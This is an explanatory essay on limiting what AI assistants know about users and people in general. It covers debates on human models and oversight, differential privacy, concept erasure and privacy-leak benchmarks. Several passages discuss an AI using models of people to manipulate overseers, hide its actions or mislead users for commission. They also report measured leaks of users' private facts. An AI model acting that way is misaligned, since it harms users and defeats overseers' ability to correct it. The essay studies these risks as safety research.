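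The other main argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* is about mistakes in building the AI. A bug changes how a system uses its knowledge, and Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the worst results are more likely if that knowledge includes what people value. They describe three ways this could happen.

An AI's designers might encode people's values wrongly, for example by swapping a plus sign for a minus sign. An AI with an accurate description of human welfare could then pursue the opposite, while a puzzle-solving AI with the same bug would just get puzzles wrong. Because of this risk, Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* proposes the principle of staying far away from any design whose failure would be worse than human extinction.

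OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A bug reversed the sign of the reward. That would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the term that kept the text natural, so the output stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

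This accident shows that a sign error can make an AI aim for what it has learned people dislike. But the researchers could fix it the next day, which supports Shah's reply. He finds the argument about wrongly encoded values unconvincing because it assumes that designers give a powerful AI a mathematical goal that they can never correct.

The second danger is manipulation. An AI that goes wrong could use a good model of human psychology to predict its overseers' mistakes and hide what it is doing. Kumar and Garrabrant say that a system with accurate models of people is "close" to one that manipulates them, and Shah agrees with this part of their case. However, the danger applies to systems that also make plans and act on them. A program that predicts which burglaries the police will fail to solve contains information useful to a burglar, but it won't commit burglaries itself.

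The third danger is that if an AI cares about exactly what its owner cares about, other people can threaten those things to get what they want from it. Shah replies that this is a consequence of successfully giving the AI its owner's values. An AI that didn't share those values would be immune to such threats, but its owner would be worse off with it.

Kumar and Garrabrant add two smaller concerns. A very detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and an AI that predicts goal-directed people might develop a goal-directed part of its own. They think human models increase the second risk only slightly.

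### What a useful AI has to know

Kumar and Garrabrant present their arguments as reasons for more research, not as decisive, and they describe several difficulties themselves. One is how to make an AI useful without detailed models of people. Even if it could prove any theorem or build any object atom by atom, someone would still need to decide what to prove or build and describe it precisely. People usually leave things out of such descriptions. They can recognise a bad result but struggle to list in advance everything that would make it bad, which is why developers train AI on human judgements.

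Tasks also reveal information about the people who set them. A transit system has to suit people's bodies, working hours and budgets. Even abstract puzzles contain clues about the people who wrote them, such as what they find difficult and where they expect a solver to go wrong.

Shah made a more general objection in a comment, which he summarises in the Alignment Newsletter. He argues that people want very specific behaviour from an AI, so it needs a lot of information from them, and an AI that understands all this information has a human model, perhaps an implicit one. In the comment, he measures the information in bits. If an AI could behave in about a million ways and only one is right, someone has to supply about 20 bits to identify it, and a general rule such as "avoid large side effects" supplies only a few.

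This resembles the limit on how far an assistant can tailor its help to one user, but here the information is about what people in general want. The argument is strongest for tasks whose goals are hard to state, like giving good advice. It is weaker when people can supply that information in another form. The rules of Go fully define a win, so a program can learn to play very well without learning anything about people. Shah himself gives AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of superhuman scientific work with little human modelling.

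He also objects that companies will probably let AI model people if this makes it more useful, unless governments coordinate very well or one developer is far ahead of the rest. The leading AI systems have in fact developed from language models that learn from human text.

### Garrabrant and Shah on what an overseer can see

Garrabrant and Shah discussed their disagreement in a recorded conversation in February 2021. By then, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models was that overseers couldn't tell whether a system that models people was also manipulating them. He no longer relied on the idea that such a system might slip into manipulation.

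He thought that after perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might be able to look inside a very capable AI and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether an AI thinking about people was trying to help or manipulate them. An honest adviser and a manipulative one both predict what the listener believes, which words she will understand and how she will react. If an AI is not supposed to think about people at all, its overseers only need to detect whether it is doing so, which is easier than judging why.

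Shah replied that how much an AI models people depends mainly on its task and much less on whether people supply the feedback. An AI that learns physics from human teachers will mostly learn physics, whereas one that sells things has to learn about customers however its developers train it.

Garrabrant persuaded Shah to qualify this. Developers can give an AI feedback on its results alone, or on its reasoning as well. If they also judge its reasoning, the AI learns much more about them, including what they consider a good argument. Shah guessed, using numbers he said he had made up, that feedback on reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about humans but a marketing system only 1% more.

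But developers have good reason to give this feedback. An AI that gets none must discover for itself how to reason, by something like evolution, and its methods may be alien and hard for people to understand or check. The risk of giving feedback on its reasoning is that the AI learns more about the people it might deceive. Garrabrant didn't claim to know which risk is greater, and he wanted researchers to work on both approaches because he was satisfied with neither.

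Shah was more hopeful about oversight and thought that an approach based on human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He also expected an AI's ignorance of people to protect them less as AI improved. An AI somewhat smarter than people would find it hard to trick them if it knew nothing about them, but a vastly smarter one with goals of its own would have a reason to study them and could learn quickly. Garrabrant agreed that ignorance could only be a temporary measure. Both thought that some tasks encourage more human modelling than others, and Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering instead of sales and marketing.

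### Keeping a secret from a good learner

Christiano has considered hiding facts about people from an AI for a narrower purpose. He worries that an AI trained to answer questions will learn to predict what a person would say instead of reporting what it knows. The two answers differ whenever the person is wrong. Hiding the facts would make prediction harder, so honest answering might become easier to learn than prediction.

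Christiano gives two main reasons for not relying on this. The first is that information about people can leak to the AI anyway. An AI that studies the world will come across things people made, which show how people think and which concepts they use. It can also learn about people from the training answers. If people repeatedly mark optimistic estimates as correct, the AI can learn that they are optimistic without reading any psychology. Christiano thinks moderate leakage might do no harm, but he would be uncomfortable depending on that.

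The second reason is that hiding information is a form of security through obscurity, where a system is safe only while nobody discovers how it works. Cryptographers avoid this by assuming that an attacker knows the whole method and lacks only a secret key, which the owner can make as hard to guess as necessary. Facts about people, unlike a key, stay the same and leave traces everywhere, while the AI gets better at finding them. Christiano therefore prefers methods that would still work if the AI understood people well, though he would reconsider if those methods failed. Another, practical problem is that testing whether an AI has hidden knowledge of people requires an adversary that doesn't already have this knowledge.

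These objections are serious for a safety plan that fails completely once the AI learns the secret. They matter less if the plan has other protections, or if the secret only has to be kept for a short time.

### Does avoiding manipulation require a user model?

An assistant can mislead someone without meaning to. Suppose it tells the woman who wants to quit her job that her savings will last five months at her current rate of spending. This is true, but she assumes the figure includes her half of the rent, which her sister has been paying. An assistant with no idea what she believes can't notice the misunderstanding. On this view, it needs a model of what would mislead her in order to avoid it.

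*Thoughts on Human Models* argues that an AI that models people could learn that they don't want to be fooled and respect that preference, but only if it learns the preference correctly. If it doesn't, the same knowledge of people helps it find the answer that looks best to them, whether or not it is true. An AI that doesn't model people may still mislead them, but only by accident.

Imagine that an assistant could describe a loan in 100 accurate ways, five of which would mislead this user. If it knows nothing about her and chooses at random, it has a 5% chance of misleading her. If it knows which five would mislead her, it will avoid them if it wants to inform her, but will always use one if it earns a commission and the misleading descriptions sell more loans. Modelling her therefore reduces the risk only if the chance that the assistant aims to sell loans rather than inform her is below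 5%. The threshold should be even lower if we count how badly she is misled, because an assistant that aims to sell would pick the most misleading of the five.

An assistant can also avoid many misunderstandings without knowing what this user believes. It can state its assumptions, give the monthly figures, and ask her to check that nothing is missing, which would have exposed the problem with the rent. A rule against frightening people without evidence also protects someone who fears a relapse, even if the assistant doesn't know about the fear.

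*Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, Yudkowsky's fiction about how to build a limited AI safely, contains the related idea that the AI should think in concepts its operators can read directly. The dangerous alternative is an AI that makes plans nobody can follow and then writes messages designed to make its operators feel they understand. For the woman with the savings, the readable version would be a spreadsheet whose formulas she can inspect, instead of an explanation written to satisfy her. The AI would still need to know which concepts people find readable, but that is knowledge about people in general and requires little or no knowledge of her.

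An assistant sometimes needs a model of its user. Someone who confuses monthly with annual interest needs a different explanation from someone who doesn't, and the assistant has to represent the confusion to correct it. A dishonest lender would also want to know about that confusion. But the assistant can usually learn about it by asking, needs the information only for that conversation, and doesn't need the person's medical history or fears. Such cases therefore justify a small, temporary model of what the user has understood, but not a lasting record of everything that might influence them.

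### What is left for language models

Language models already model people in detail, and developers can't make them as ignorant of people as a behaviorist genie without training a different kind of system. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest one, an AI that learns in computer-generated worlds instead of from human text and video. Such a system may suit some work in science and engineering, but an assistant that doesn't understand people can't help much with writing a resignation letter.

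The argument about audits also applies, on a smaller scale, to user models, which developers can still withhold from an assistant. When a user judges an assistant's advice, she is the auditor. An assistant that knows only about people in general can make bad advice attractive to most of them. One that also knows that she distrusts banks, admires her sister and wants to be told to leave can tailor bad advice to her. She could get a more independent judgment by showing the advice to someone the assistant knows nothing about.

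The argument about bugs also applies here, because a badly trained assistant can target lonely or gullible users only if it can identify them.

Withholding a user model is a weak safeguard by itself, since the assistant will infer some of it again from the conversation. It can still be valuable in combination with other safeguards. If three safeguards each work 60% of the time and fail independently, at least one works in $1 - 0.4^3 \approx 94\%$ of cases, but if they always fail together, the figure stays at 60%. Good incentives and honest training may fail together, because both depend on the developers having specified the right aim. Withholding information about the user can still protect that person if the aim is wrong.

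It is also easier to check whether a system lacks a user model than whether it lacks a human model. To measure how much an AI's behaviour depends on human psychology, researchers would ideally repeat its training in worlds where people think differently, which they can't do. But users differ from one another, so researchers can compare how the system responds to, for example, users who are in debt and users who aren't, and measure how much its answers reveal about which group a user is in.

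## How can information about a user be limited with a guarantee?

Comparing an assistant's answers to different users can reveal a leak but can't rule one out, because researchers may ask the wrong questions or miss a pattern that a later AI finds. A guarantee has to limit what anyone could learn about a user, whatever else they know and however much computing power they have. Differential privacy does this by adding randomness to the user's data.

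### An answer that may be false

In local differential privacy, the user's own device randomizes her data before sending it, so she doesn't have to trust the company that receives it. A randomizing procedure $M$ satisfies the definition with parameter $\epsilon$ if, for any two values $x$ and $x'$ that her data could take and any output $y$,

$$\Pr[M(x)=y] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=y].$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0, the probability of each output is the same whatever the truth is, so the output reveals nothing about the truth. A larger $\epsilon$ lets the output depend more on the truth.

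Randomized response, a survey technique from the 1960s, is the simplest example. To answer a yes/no question, the device sends the true answer with probability $e^{\epsilon}/(1+e^{\epsilon})$ and the opposite answer otherwise. With $\epsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$, it sends the true answer with probability 0.75.

Suppose 10% of an assistant's users have recently been depressed, and it asks the woman who wants to quit her job whether she has been. Before she answers, the odds that she has are 1 to 9. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone who has been depressed (0.75) as from someone who hasn't (0.25), so it raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Three quarters of the users who send a "yes" have not been depressed, so anyone who sends one can plausibly deny having been depressed.

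In *The Price of Privacy in Untrusted Recommendation Engines*, Banerjee, Hegde and Massoulié (2012) note that nothing the recipient later computes from the answer can weaken the guarantee. This matters especially if AI keeps improving. The method also doesn't have to be secret, because a company, or an AI far more capable than today's, can know exactly how the device works and still not know how the random draw came out. This avoids Christiano's objection to safety plans that depend on an AI never discovering a fixed set of facts.

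### Why repeated conversations use up the guarantee

If the assistant asks again in the next conversation and the device makes a new random draw, a second "yes" triples the odds again, to 9 to 9, or 50%. A third raises them to 27 to 9, or 75%. The epsilons of separate releases add up, so three answers have a total of $3 \ln 3 \approx 3.3$, which allows the odds to change by a factor of up to 27. After nine answers, the majority answer is right 95% of the time.

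The device can prevent this by making one draw, storing the result and sending it every time. Three copies of the same "yes" reveal no more than one. But the device has to draw again if the truth changes, for example when she recovers.

Answers to different questions can also reveal the same fact. Suppose depression, sick leave and a particular prescription always occur together. If the device randomizes its answers about them separately, the company in effect receives three answers about her depression. A limit of $\ln 3$ on each fact therefore doesn't give her a limit of $\ln 3$ overall. None of this protects what she types. If she writes that she can't face another winter like the last one, the assistant receives that sentence with no noise added.

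### Randomizing a profile

An assistant needs more than one yes-or-no answer about its user. *Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies local differential privacy to a whole profile in which the user has marked each fact as shared or withheld. In the paper's example, a French-speaking cultural project manager asks an assistant to rephrase a text about his skills. He shares his language and occupation, but withholds his degree and his work history, which consists of internships in European cultural projects. Deleting the withheld facts isn't enough to hide them, because someone could guess at both from his occupation.

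The guarantee compares any two profiles that have the same request, the same fields and the same shared facts, and differ only in the withheld values. The released profile must be almost equally likely for both, within a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. In the simpler of two methods, DP-SLOT, the user's own software does the following before it sends anything to the assistant:

1. It copies the shared facts unchanged.
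2. For each withheld fact, it takes a fixed public list of categories, such as 12 groups of occupations or 10 levels of education.
3. It scores from 0 to 1 how close the true value is to each category.
4. It divides $\epsilon$ equally among the withheld facts and picks a category for each at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\epsilon_i s/2}$, where $\epsilon_i$ is that fact's share and $s$ is the category's score.

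The second method, DP-BLOCK, also accounts for relationships between facts. A small model uses the names of the fields to identify which shared facts would reveal a withheld one, and the software then randomizes those too. It also chooses the random values for related facts together, favouring plausible combinations. These decisions never use the withheld values, so they don't use up any of $\epsilon$.

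With a total $\epsilon$ of 64, DP-BLOCK changed the project manager's occupation to "managers", his internships to "clerical support workers" and his master's degree to a bachelor's. DP-SLOT sent his occupation unchanged but described his work history as "plant and machine operators". The assistant therefore receives some false facts that aren't marked as false. This could matter when it gives career advice, though perhaps not when it rephrases a text.

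Li and colleagues tested the methods on 500 real requests with matching profiles and synthetic sharing preferences, using values of $\epsilon$ from 2 to 8,192. DP-BLOCK kept 89% of the shared facts and never disclosed more than 35% of the withheld ones. DP-SLOT kept 98% of the shared facts but usually disclosed more of the withheld ones. Methods that randomize the entire profile kept at most 18% of the shared facts when they disclosed as little as DP-BLOCK. DP-Fusion did better on free-text profiles when $\epsilon$ was 256 or less, but at the highest settings it disclosed 73% of the withheld facts.

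At most of these settings, the formal guarantee is much weaker than the measured disclosure rates suggest. With $\epsilon = 2$, an observer's odds can change by a factor of at most 7.4, which would raise a 10% suspicion to 45%. With $\epsilon = 64$, the factor is about $6 \times 10^{27}$, which rules out almost nothing. But a small $\epsilon$ makes the released categories nearly random. Suppose two withheld facts share an $\epsilon$ of 2, and one category scores 0.9 and another 0.5. The higher-scoring category is then only 1.22 times as likely to be released as the other.

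The guarantee also limits only what the released profile reveals beyond what the request and the shared facts already reveal. In a separate test, an attacker tried to pick the true value of a withheld fact from five candidates. It often succeeded even when the released profile disclosed little, because it could use the request and the shared facts.

It is hard to say how much help the user loses. The AI judge that compared the answers was given only the task and the two answers, so it couldn't tell which answer suited the user. When the profiles were lists of facts, it preferred answers written without any profile to those written with the full profile by 27 percentage points. The public lists also have no categories for debts or illness, so if the woman withheld her debts, the software would simply delete them, and the assistant would have to advise her without that information.

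As with randomized response, the software can reuse a released profile without weakening the guarantee, but each new draw adds to the total privacy loss. A DP-SLOT profile can be used for any request. DP-BLOCK's choices may depend on the request, so a profile drawn for one request may not suit another.

### What privacy costs a recommender

Randomizing the messages users send makes it harder for a company to learn what its users like in general. Banerjee and colleagues calculate how much harder it becomes for a recommender that has to learn which films are similar. Each user sends only a randomized message. The system uses these messages to group similar films, then publishes the groups, and users' own devices choose recommendations from them.

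The basic lower bound on the number of users comes from counting information. Under local differential privacy, one user's message carries at most $\epsilon$ nats about her data, whatever else the recipient knows. Learning how $N$ films are sorted into two groups takes $N$ bits if every arrangement is equally likely. With $\epsilon = \ln 3$, each user supplies at most 1.58 bits, so a system with 10,000 films needs at least about 6,300 users.

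A system can come close to this minimum if each user has rated a fixed share of all the films, or if only the ratings are secret, not which films she has seen. But most people have seen only a tiny share of a large catalogue, and they may want to hide which films those are. A private system then usually asks about films that the user hasn't seen, and these uninformative replies obscure the informative ones.

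The difference is greatest when each user has rated a single film. Without privacy, the system needs about $N \ln N$ users, or 92,000 for 10,000 films. With privacy, the number grows with $N^2$, which is 100 million if we ignore constant factors. When each user has rated a small number of films, $w$, it grows with $N^2/w$. The bounds of $N^2$ and $N^2/w$ assume that the system doesn't adapt its questions to earlier answers. If it does, Banerjee and colleagues prove only that the number of users needed grows at least as fast as $N \log N$.

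People also differ in how much privacy they want, so a company could let each user choose her own $\epsilon$. *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets* (Cyffers and Ziani, 2026) examines whether this improves the estimate of an average, such as users' average savings, when a trusted company adds the noise. It compares the best known method that gives each person a separate $\epsilon$ with a simpler rule. Under the simpler rule, the company chooses one $\epsilon$, discards the data of everyone who wants more protection than it provides, and treats the rest alike. With two levels of privacy, the simpler rule's squared error is at most four times that of the best known method, and usually much closer to it. With many levels, the gap can be larger. The simpler rule gives users who chose weak protection more than they asked for, but it leaves out the people who care most about privacy,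 who may differ from everyone else.

A company with hundreds of millions of users can learn about people in general from very noisy data, because the errors average out. An assistant helping one woman with a question about her job has only her answer, and if that answer is wrong a quarter of the time, other users' data can't correct it.

### How much can tailoring gain?

The exact loss depends on the task, but a general limit follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let $S$ be the user's state and $A$ the assistant's action, as before. Suppose each pair of state and action has a payoff, and the best and worst payoffs differ by $R$. The derivation compares an assistant that tailors its actions to the user with one that takes each action just as often but assigns the actions to users at random.

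The shuffled assistant can't do better on average than one that always takes the single best action for everyone. The tailored assistant can beat the shuffled one by at most $R\delta$, where $\delta$ is the total variation distance between their distributions of states and actions, meaning the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality states that $\delta \le \sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. When one distribution is the shuffled version of the other, $D$ is exactly the mutual information $I(S;A)$ in nats. Therefore

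$$\text{gain from tailoring} \le R\sqrt{\frac{I(S;A)}{2}}.$$

To check this, suppose there are two equally likely types of user, and the assistant scores 1 if its action matches the user's type and 0 if not. Without tailoring, it scores 0.5 on average. With randomized response at $\epsilon = \ln 3$, it scores 0.75 on average, a gain of 0.25. The action then carries about 0.131 nats of information about the user, so the limit on the gain is about 0.256. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of accuracy.

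| How often the answer is true | Information (nats) | Actual gain | Limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| 75% | 0.131 | 0.25 | 0.256 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.40 | 0.429 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.589 |

An assistant's action can't carry more information about the user than the history it is based on, so limiting the information the assistant receives also limits what it can gain. But the limit on the gain is proportional to the square root of the information, so a designer has to cut the information to a quarter to halve that limit.

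The derivation doesn't depend on what the payoff measures. It could be how much the woman benefits from advice, or how much a lender earns by selling her a loan. If the two payoffs have the same range, a cap in nats puts the same limit on help as on manipulation. To favour help, a designer has to choose which facts get through. Knowing about her debts is useful to both an adviser and a lender, while knowing that she fears falling ill again is probably more useful to someone who wants to frighten her.

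The formula limits only the gain over the best untailored action. If one sales pitch works on nearly everyone, an assistant can use it with no information about the user, and the formula does not limit its success. This matters because general techniques produced most of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, while personal information added less than half a point.

The cap also applies only to the average over users. If 2% of them are easy to exploit, identifying every one with certainty takes an average of only 0.098 nats per user, less than the 0.131 nats in the randomized response example. A system could therefore do this under a cap of 0.1 nats. Differential privacy is stricter because it applies to each person. With $\epsilon = \ln 3$, one answer can raise the probability that a particular user is among the 2% to at most 5.8%.

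### When the person games the system

In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) prove a related theorem about people who manipulate the system that is learning about them. In their model, a government pays people to travel in cleaner ways and offers more to those who need more persuading. It learns what each person is like from her choices, so someone who would cycle without being paid can pretend to prefer her car to get a larger payment.

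Her gain from pretending is at most

$$R\sqrt{\frac{D}{2}},$$

where $R$ is the range of her expected benefit across the possible payments, and $D$ is the KL divergence between the payments she would be offered if she were honest and if she pretended. The proof also uses Pinsker's inequality. Each choice she makes can add only a limited amount to $D$, which is why the limit on her gain grows at most with the square root of the number of earlier choices.

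Pretending also means driving on days when she would rather cycle. Araldo and colleagues use this loss to calculate how long honesty remains the better strategy. If each choice adds at most 0.02 to $D$, and she loses at least 30% of $R$ each time she pretends, she can't come out ahead in the first nine rounds. In simulations based on travel choices in London, the loss from pretending exceeded the gain.

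A system that learns slowly is thus harder for its users to game. An assistant that receives a new randomized answer in every conversation also learns more over time. After 100 conversations, it may have up to 100 times as much information as after one, and the limit on its gain from tailoring may be up to ten times as high, but never above $R$. But an assistant that manipulates its user doesn't have to give up anything comparable to a pleasant ride to work, so the theorem's argument about deterrence doesn't protect the user.

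### Keeping the useful part

Randomized response adds the same noise whether or not the assistant needs the fact. Two methods from information theory try to be more selective. Let $X$ be everything in the user's data and $Z$ the version that she releases. The information bottleneck compresses the data while keeping what it reveals about a useful fact $T$:

$$\min I(X;Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(T;Z) \ge c.$$

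The privacy funnel keeps the data as informative as possible in general while hiding a confidential fact $C$:

$$\min I(C;Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(X;Z) \ge r.$$

*From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (2014) describes the bottleneck and the funnel as opposites, though they look alike. The bottleneck keeps information about one chosen fact and discards as much else as it can, while the funnel removes information about one chosen fact and keeps the rest. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) combines these aims in the stricter goal that the recipient should be able to infer the fact the task requires, but no other fact about the user.

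Suppose the woman's assistant needs to know whether she is in debt, and she wants to hide her depression. If the two were unrelated, she could release the first fact and withhold the second, so that $I(C;Z) = 0$ while $Z$ remains useful. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls this perfect privacy.

But debt and depression often go together. Suppose half of users are in debt, and 30% of those in debt have been depressed, compared with 10% of the others. If a user truthfully reveals that she is in debt, the probability that she has been depressed rises from 20% to 30%. On average, a truthful answer about debt gives 0.047 bits of information about whether she has been depressed. She can reduce this disclosure only by making her answer about debt less reliable.

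If she wants to hide the debts themselves, the useful fact is also the confidential one. Then $I(T;Z)$ and $I(C;Z)$ are equal, so no method can make one large and the other small. An answer that is right 75% of the time gives 0.19 bits about her debts to both the assistant advising her and any lender who obtains it.

These methods can still help if the assistant needs less than the whole fact. To advise her on whether to resign, it may only need to know if her savings would cover six months of repayments. That answer reveals much less than a bank statement, though a lender could still use it to decide when to approach her. To calculate the best release, a company also has to know how all these facts are related among users, and it may have to collect a lot of sensitive data to find out.

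### Removing an attribute from a network

Deleting facts from a profile doesn't stop a language model from inferring them, so some researchers try to remove the inferred information from the model's activations. In adversarial training, one network does the task while a second, the adversary, is trained to predict an attribute such as gender from the first network's activations. The first network is trained both to do its task and to make the adversary fail.

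Successful adversarial training shows only that one adversary failed to recover the attribute. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, report that adversarial training can be unstable and often removes the attribute incompletely. A new classifier trained afterwards may recover it.

Concept erasure is usually applied to a trained network's activations. A method called LEACE makes the smallest change that gives two groups, such as men and women, the same average activations. On the data used to fit the method, no linear probe can then do better than guessing. But the groups' activations can still differ in other ways. Suppose an activation is always 0 for women and either −1 or 1 for men, with equal probability. The average is 0 for both groups, so a linear probe learns nothing from it, but a program that squares the number can identify everyone's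 gender.

Simai and colleagues train two networks together to remove such patterns as well. An encoder turns the activations into a new list of numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the activations from this list and the person's true gender. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and any statistical dependence between the list and gender. Because the decoder receives the gender separately, the encoder can leave it out without making the reconstruction worse.

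They tested this on short professional biographies, using activations from BERT, an early language model. After erasure, a classifier guessed gender correctly about 56% of the time, which is close to chance. Another classifier still identified the person's profession, out of 28, about 74% of the time. At a similar level of erasure, profession accuracy was only 61% with the best earlier method, even though that method used information about professions and the new one did not. On activations from a small Llama model, accuracy was about 63% for gender and 81% for profession. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, pursue the same aim by projecting the activations so that the two groups' whole distributions match, not just their averages.

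Simai and colleagues also prove that erasure is complete if the reconstruction is perfect and the new list is fully independent of gender, but training may not achieve both conditions. The proof also assumes that everything else worth keeping is independent of gender. If it isn't, no method can keep all of it and hide gender completely, because some of it will reveal gender. The assumption is doubtful for professions and plainly false for depression and sick leave.

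### How erasure can create a leak

When the attribute is related to the task, removing it can even expose it in a new way. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear methods. For example, suppose that 80% of the depressed people who use the woman's assistant are in debt, but only 40% of its other users are. The assistant's network has one internal score, which is 1 for users in debt and 0 for everyone else. The average score is therefore 0.8 for depressed users and 0.4 for the others, so the score reveals something about whether a user is depressed.

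To make the averages equal, an eraser could subtract 0.4 from every depressed user's score:

| | In debt | Not in debt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed users | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Other users | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

A linear probe can no longer detect depression from the scores of the whole population. But anyone who knows that a user is in debt can tell from her score whether she has been depressed, because it is 0.6 if she has and 1 if she hasn't. Before the erasure, everyone in debt had the same score. In a real network the scores would overlap more, but He and colleagues prove that some linear difference of this kind must remain whenever the task and the attribute are related, the averages are equal and the task is still linearly readable.

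They found such a leak in activations computed from 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Among images of patients with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% among those without one. After LEACE, an attacker who had only the activations did worse at detecting tubes than someone who guessed from the diagnosis. A company that ran this common check would have concluded that the activations were safe. Yet among images with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube.

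He and colleagues propose removing the differences within each diagnosis and accepting what the diagnosis itself implies. In the example of debt and depression, this would leave the original scores unchanged. With their method, linear classifiers regained most of the accuracy they had lost under LEACE, and the leak stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. The method's guarantee still covers only linear differences in the data used to fit it.

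In these studies, the developer erases an attribute from a fixed list of numbers and then shares the list. A language model continues to process the conversation after the erasure, so its later layers may infer the attribute again. To rely on erasure in an assistant, a developer would have to test the assistant's answers as well as the activations at the point of erasure.

### An adversary that already knows the answer

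Any such test must also distinguish what the network reveals from what the tester already knew. A commenter on Christiano's post *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* suggests designs in which an AI forgets a fact no matter how often people tell it. The comment links to *Policy restrictions and Secret keeping AI*, which sketches an AI that chooses the best policy from a restricted set.

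A reply points out that limiting mutual information in practice means training the AI against an adversary. The adversary tries to extract the forbidden fact from the AI's internal states, and training continues until the adversary fails. But this works only if the adversary doesn't already have the fact. Otherwise it can answer correctly without using the internal states, so its success doesn't show whether they contain the fact.

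This is not a problem for a fact about one user. Before seeing the activations, an adversary guessing whether she is in debt is right half the time. If it is right 75% of the time after seeing them, the activations must have supplied information.

Some facts the AI must not know may be about people in general, such as that frightened people are easier to influence. Such a fact is the same for every user, so an adversary trained to answer questions about people will learn it whether or not the AI knows it. Researchers could give the adversary too little time or computing power to learn the fact on its own, but then the AI might know it and store it in a form the adversary is too weak to decode.

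## Can an AI know a lot about its user and be restricted in how it uses it?

Noise and erasure are meant to keep a fact from the assistant. A developer can instead let the assistant have the fact and restrict how the assistant uses it. The assistant could then consider the recent depression of the woman who wants to quit her job when giving her advice, but leave it out of an email to her landlord. This protects her only if the assistant can tell the two situations apart and reliably treats them differently.

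### Five parts of an information flow

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory behind this approach in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Under contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. The same fact can be fine in one flow and a violation in another, depending on five things:

| Part of the flow | Advice about her job | Email to her landlord |
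|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman | The assistant, writing for her |
| Recipient | The assistant | The landlord |
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Type of information | Recent depression | Recent depression |
| Condition of transfer | She shares it to get advice | She has not agreed to share it |

Changing one detail of a situation can change whether an assistant may share what it knows. If a user asks it to tell her landlord that she paid late because she was ill, the email can mention an illness, though perhaps not which one. If the information is about her sister, whose depression the user mentioned in passing, the user's own permission may not be enough.

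The norms come from familiar relationships, such as those between patients and doctors or tenants and landlords. Some new flows of information, such as those from one person's agent to a shop's agent, have no settled norm yet. The theory also deals mainly with passing information on. If the assistant uses her wish for reassurance to flatter her, no one else learns anything about her, so flattery and manipulation need separate rules.

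### How often assistants break the norms

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had memories of ten invented people, with an average of 147 facts about each. The models wrote messages for about 45 tasks per person, such as applying for a bank loan. GPT-5 judged whether each message needed each fact or should leave it out, from the viewpoints of people with strong, moderate and little concern about privacy. The test used only the judgements on which all three viewpoints agreed, so it covers fairly clear violations.

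Each model attempted every task five times. The first column shows the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have, and the second shows how much of the necessary information it included.

| Model | Revealed inappropriately | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
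| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-4o revealed the least, but it also left out more of what the recipients needed than any other model. Violations accumulated with use. GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40, and the figure reached 25.1% when it did every task five times. Even a small risk per message adds up. If an assistant has a 1% chance of revealing the woman's depression in each message that should omit it, the chance that it does so at least once in 40 such messages is $1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%$.

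Models often shared information on the right subject but included the wrong details. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts it needed and 14.3% of the financial facts it didn't need. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents that serve several users, reports a violation rate of 53.0% for facts that seemed relevant to a decision but shouldn't have affected it, compared with 1.6% for unrelated personal facts. If a tenant's rent is late, an assistant is therefore unlikely to tell the landlord about her taste in films, but more likely to mention her depression, which seems to explain the late payment.

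Newer models still leak sensitive information. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), Tamber, Puri and colleagues had 599 people judge messages that agents had written, then used these judgements to guide two AI judges in assessing other models. GPT-5.5 leaked in 23.3% of the test scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7 in 34.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 41.4%. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the test included only scenarios in which other models had leaked. Two people judging the same message agreed about 78% of the time on whether it leaked anything, so an assistant can't satisfy everyone by learning a single norm.

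*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 models with access to a user's messages, calendar, to-do list and other apps. Twelve leaked in more than half of the 117 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro included all the required information in 96.6% of scenarios, more than any other model, but leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 included it in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%, so a model can be useful and still leak fairly rarely. The scenarios came from an automated search for failures, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating everyday risk.

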